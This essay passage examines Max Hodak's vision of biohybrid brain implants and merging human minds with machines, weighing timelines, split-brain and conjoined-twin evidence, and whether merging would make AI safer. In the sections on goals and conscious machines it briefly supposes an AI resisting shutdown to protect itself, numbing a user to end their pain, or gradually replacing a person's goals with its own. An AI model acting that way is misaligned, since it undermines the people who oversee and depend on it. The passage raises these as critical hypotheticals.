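Hodak's first prediction, which he gave to TechCrunch, is that biohybrid implants will be available to patients in need by 2035. That is demanding but possible. If the first human test happens in early 2028, the company will have about seven years for safety studies, a larger trial and approval. PRIMA, a much simpler device, took two years just to get from the end of its main trial to European approval. Hodak told Scientific American that in the US there are often "multiyear delays" between clear evidence that a treatment is worth trying and the first patients receiving it.

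His second date is harder to believe. He expects the technology to be "really ubiquitous" by the late 2040s. If that means 100 million people, a little over 1% of the world's population, surgeons would have to perform about 21,000 operations a day from 2035 to 2048. Safer surgery and robots could help, but someone would still have to pay, and Hodak says healthcare runs on a "fixed bucket of money" that can't grow tenfold.

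Earlier forecasts are also a reason for caution. In 2017, Musk guessed that a device for people without disabilities was 8 to 10 years away. That period ends in 2027, and the best-known users of brain implants are still people who are paralyzed or have lost the ability to speak.

Even if Hodak is right about both dates, his own view of AI implies that the implants will come too late for most people. He told Moonshots that AGI and superintelligence are "definitely happening", and that he has an "event horizon" between 2030 and 2035 beyond which he can't see. A few patients might have biohybrid implants by then, but nearly everyone else would not. This weakens both the competitive form of the merger thesis and Musk's safety argument, which depends on widespread merging before AI gets too far ahead.

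Slower AI progress would give implants a better chance. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. If these forecasts are right, Hodak's implants would become common at about the same time as AI reaches that level.

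Still, that milestone covers every such occupation, so AI would surpass people in many of them much earlier. An implant in 2048 would not help a programmer whose job AI took over in 2032. The medians also leave a large chance that the milestone comes sooner.

AI could also speed up the development of implants. Hodak told Scientific American that AI is already accelerating progress in many fields, and it might help design better cells or work out what signals to send. But neurons take weeks to grow, and trials take months or years to show whether a graft is safe. If implants arrive early only because very capable AI helped build them, people will have to live with that AI before they can merge with it.

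## Hodak's alternative: joining brains and machines into one mind

Hodak wants to connect a brain to a machine, or to another brain, so closely that the two share one conscious experience. This gives "merging" a clearer meaning than a faster link does. If it worked, it might also let people outlive their bodies. It would not by itself make AI safe, because a mind that was partly machine could have goals the person never chose. Nobody has built such a connection, and the natural cases that come closest are hard to interpret.

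### Why Hodak links implants to longer life

Hodak told TechCrunch that BCIs are a "longevity-adjacent story". In *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, he said that medicine has made progress against heart disease and cancer, but everyone still dies. He would rather avoid those diseases than cure them, by keeping the brain healthy and treating the rest of the body as replaceable parts. In line with this idea, Science Corporation's smallest project, Vessel, aims to turn the hospital machines that take over from a failing heart or lungs into something a patient could take home.

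A brain without a working body would still need a world to experience. Hodak pointed out to Y Combinator that everything people perceive reaches the brain through the cranial and spinal nerves. A device that supplied all of those signals could therefore simulate a world. He predicts that by 2035 a patient dying of pancreatic cancer will be able to choose to be "inserted into the matrix" instead of dying.

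The original brain would still age, so Hodak also wants the mind to be able to extend beyond it. He distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. Computer chips can already be intelligent, but nobody knows whether they can be conscious. In his view, AI research leads to superintelligent machines, while BCI research leads to conscious machines that people "can be part of".

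He thinks BCIs are also the only way to test a theory of consciousness. In *What's the future of connecting our tech to our brains?* (2025), he told the neuroscientist David Eagleman that scientists can explain an animal's behaviour without mentioning what it experiences, so behaviour can't show whether a theory is right, and someone has to have the experience. His example is a new sense for perceiving a three-dimensional field at a distance, which no human organ can do. If engineers used a theory to design that sense and it felt as predicted, the user would have strong evidence for the theory. Everyone else would have to rely on the user's report or get the implant themselves.

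### From two hemispheres to a larger mind

The plan depends on the binding problem, the question of how the activity of many neurons becomes one experience. When a bluebird flies past, different parts of the brain process its colour, movement and song, but a person perceives a single bird.

Hodak's argument starts with the brain's two hemispheres. Each handles the opposite half of the visual field, yet people see one scene. The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, joins the hemispheres, and Hodak told Arena Magazine that this cable is "just electrical pulses". He reasons that if pulses along a cable can bind two hemispheres into one experience, a similar cable might add a device or another person's brain. The boundary of the person would then expand, perhaps to include four hemispheres, a device or a whole group of people.

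Conversation also creates matching activity in two brains, but the speakers remain separate minds. Hodak suspects that a link produces one mind once its strength passes some point between that of a conversation and that of the corpus callosum, though he admits that nobody knows where that point is.

Musk wants more bandwidth so that people can communicate with AI faster, whereas Hodak wants enough to join brain and machine in a single experience. He estimates that the corpus callosum carries only tens of megabits per second, which a home internet connection can match. Reaching enough neurons is much harder. A biohybrid device with 100,000 electrodes would have one for every 2,000 fibres in the corpus callosum.

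Hodak says some of the physics is also missing. In December 2025 he said it was very possible that people would work this out "within the next decade". He had been less definite that February, when he told Eagleman that a silicon system as good as a brain would need a breakthrough worth several Nobel prizes, and said only that this was not a hundred years off. He thought a link on the scale of the corpus callosum was less than 20 years away.

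Connecting two brains might not require the missing physics, because brains are already known to be conscious. Hodak imagines a long-married couple, one of whom is terminally ill. If their brains had been joined for long enough, losing one brain might be like having a stroke and recovering. Eagleman wasn't sure he would enjoy being connected to someone else, and Hodak agreed that it isn't for everybody. This version needs the least new science, but it contains no AI, so it wouldn't make AI safer.

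### Evidence from split brains and conjoined twins

Surgeons have occasionally cut the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Fernandez's *New findings in split-brain science* (2025) describes what happens when such a patient holds a comb in the left hand with their eyes closed. The right hemisphere recognises the comb but can't speak, and the left hemisphere, which can, doesn't know it is there. The patient can't name the object but will use it to comb their hair. Hodak sees such cases as a sign of two agents in one head. If cutting a connection can split a mind this way, it might be possible to merge two minds by connecting them.

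Researchers disagree about whether the surgery creates two minds. Yair Pinto and colleagues studied two patients in 2017 and concluded that their perception was divided but their consciousness was not. On this view, OUPblog explains, one agent sees the whole visual field and controls the whole body but can't compare something on the left with something on the right. If they are right, a mind can stay whole without the corpus callosum, and Hodak has less reason to think that a similar cable would join two minds. But both patients had the surgery decades earlier, and Discover notes that their brains might have developed other ways to share information.

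A more recent case suggests that a small link can be enough. One patient's surgeon had to stop early and left about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum. Six years later, Michael Miller's team at UC Santa Barbara found no sign of disconnection, and the patient's brain activity looked normal.

This helps Hodak's case, because a device might need far fewer than 200 million connections. The corpus callosum is about ten centimetres long, so if its fibres were spread evenly, one centimetre would hold about 20 million. That is still 200 times the number of electrodes in the device Hodak thinks would be easy to make. The patient's hemispheres had also worked together for his whole life before the operation, unlike two strangers' brains. Miller's team doesn't yet know whether unity requires a critical number of fibres or comes in degrees.

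The closest natural example of what Hodak wants to build is the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006. A bridge of nerve tissue connects their thalami, which are relays deep in the brain. They can reportedly see through each other's eyes to some degree and share tastes and sensations. The novelist Peter Watts, who has followed their story for years, writes in *HemiHive, in Hiding* that they also share control of their limbs.

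Hodak told Y Combinator that the twins can coordinate on tasks without speaking. But each seems to have her own inner voice and doesn't confuse it with her sister's. They therefore seem to share experiences while remaining two people, which falls short of the single mind Hodak envisions. He wants to know whether what one twin sees appears to the other as extra visual field or as something more like imagination. He says nobody has studied this as deeply as he would like.

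The twins' brains also grew together from before birth. Hodak told Y Combinator about people born with cataracts who had them removed as adults and could not make sense of what they saw. He said the brain has critical periods, after which some connections are very hard to form. Adults joined to a machine might face the same limit.

A cable might also be the wrong kind of link. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *abandoning functionalism some intuition pumps*, includes the theory that the shape of an electromagnetic field sets the boundary of each experience. If that theory is right, a device could exchange all the right pulses with a brain and still remain outside its experience. Hodak admits that some physics is missing, which leaves this possibility open.

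### What "merging" would mean

Critics of the merger thesis complain that its supporters rarely define merging. A reply in another forum discussion, *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, called merging with AI "under-defined" and asked for an actual explanation of how BCIs would help with alignment. Hodak uses the word carefully, to mean shared experience. By that standard, exchanging messages with an AI is not merging with it, however fast the messages travel.

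The definition would be hard to apply. Scientists still disagree about how many minds a split-brain patient has, even though they can test the patient in a laboratory. A user might also feel at one with a machine simply because it predicted their wishes well. And Hodak's definition explains what merging is but doesn't answer the reply's other question, how merging would help with alignment. That depends more on the joined mind's goals than on its borders.

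### Whose goals would guide the joined mind

A smoker who is trying to quit has one stream of experience and two conflicting aims. Joining a person to a machine could produce a similar conflict, and shared experience would not determine which aim prevailed.

Watts told Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?* that separated hemispheres develop different tastes, opinions and even religious beliefs. His claim assumes that the surgery creates two minds, which Pinto's team disputes. If he is right, the corpus callosum may normally keep the hemispheres' aims aligned, and a strong enough link might do the same for a person and an AI, though the person's aims could shift towards the AI's.

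Hodak came closest to addressing this when he told Eagleman that connecting two people would mean averaging them to some degree. Two spouses might accept that, but if a machine did most of the reasoning, the average could be much closer to the machine. He told Arena Magazine that the new cortical areas he hopes to add would come "pre-trained to have some reasoning capability" to improve people's decisions. Whoever trained them would influence what their users considered a good decision. The designers would still have to align the machine before connecting it, as they would with a faster link.

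A supporter could reply that a machine that felt its user's pain would have a reason not to hurt them, which makes this a better safety argument than Musk's. But the machine could stop the pain by numbing the user, and it wouldn't feel the pain of people outside the link. Hodak didn't make this argument to Eagleman, Y Combinator, TechCrunch or Arena Magazine, and he didn't tell them whose goals would prevail.

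### Whether a conscious machine would be safer

Hodak didn't claim in those interviews that conscious machines would be safer than unconscious ones, and his views give little reason to expect it. He suspects that intelligent behavior and experience can each occur without the other. If they are that independent, knowing that an AI is conscious wouldn't help much in predicting what it will do. People are conscious and still harm one another. An AI that could suffer might understand suffering better, but it might also resist being switched off to protect itself.

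Hodak worries that experience itself could disappear. He explains the risk with the animated series *Pantheon*, in which people upload their minds to computers. The copies might be highly intelligent but feel nothing, and nobody would have a reliable way to check. The philosopher Susan Schneider told John Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that if microchips can't support consciousness, the most intelligent entities on Earth might not be conscious. It would be a great loss if such machines replaced people, but their lack of consciousness has little bearing on whether they would try to.

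### Whether the person would survive

Schneider also doubts that a person would survive merging. She imagines a shop in 2040 that sells a package called "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If the self depends on a working brain, replacing too much of the brain with chips would at some point kill the customer. She calls this "brain drain". She argues that even a single chip could be risky if it changed the person too radically or interfered with consciousness.

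Hodak agrees with part of this. He told Eagleman that a perfect simulation of his brain, made by a scan that destroyed the original, would not make him feel better about dying of cancer. He wants his experience to continue while his mind spreads into another brain or a machine. The biohybrid interface fits this goal better than Schneider's shop does, because it adds living neurons and leaves the original brain in place. Schneider would stick to slow, biological enhancements.

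Hodak and Schneider differ more over how much a person can change. Hodak accepts that joining two people would cause significant "personality drift", while Schneider fears that sudden, radical changes could end the original person's existence. Hodak doesn't think argument can settle this. His friends split evenly on whether an upload would be the same person, and he thinks people choose a side early in life and reason from there. He also concedes that sleep breaks continuity every night, which weakens the case for making continuity the test of survival.

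Accepting drift also makes the problem of goals worse. If a machine's goals gradually replaced a woman's over ten years, without any break in her experience, she would have survived by Hodak's standard. An alignment researcher would see a failure, because nobody with her original goals would be left to object.

### Who could write to the mind

Someone with a two-way implant could face threats from companies and governments as well as from AI. Schneider told Horgan that without legal protection, companies could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder and dictatorships would have "the ultimate mind control device". *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay published by MIT, argues that careless use of AI in neural interfaces could cost people "sovereignty over the mind". The forum reply objected to giving unaligned AI systems access to anyone's neural state.

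When TechCrunch asked Hodak about hacking, he answered, "I worry a lot more about Twitter than I do about these things." He said he was more concerned about people being manipulated through their eyes than through a brain interface. That is reasonable now, when social media reaches billions of people and very few have implants, but it is less reassuring for the late 2040s, when he expects the technology to be everywhere.

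People can also put down a phone or doubt a post because they know where it came from. The Hogan twins can apparently still tell whose thoughts are whose. Hodak hopes that a strong enough link would make people lose track of where one brain ends and another begins. They could not then easily tell a planted thought from their own, so manipulation would be harder to notice the more completely his plan succeeded.
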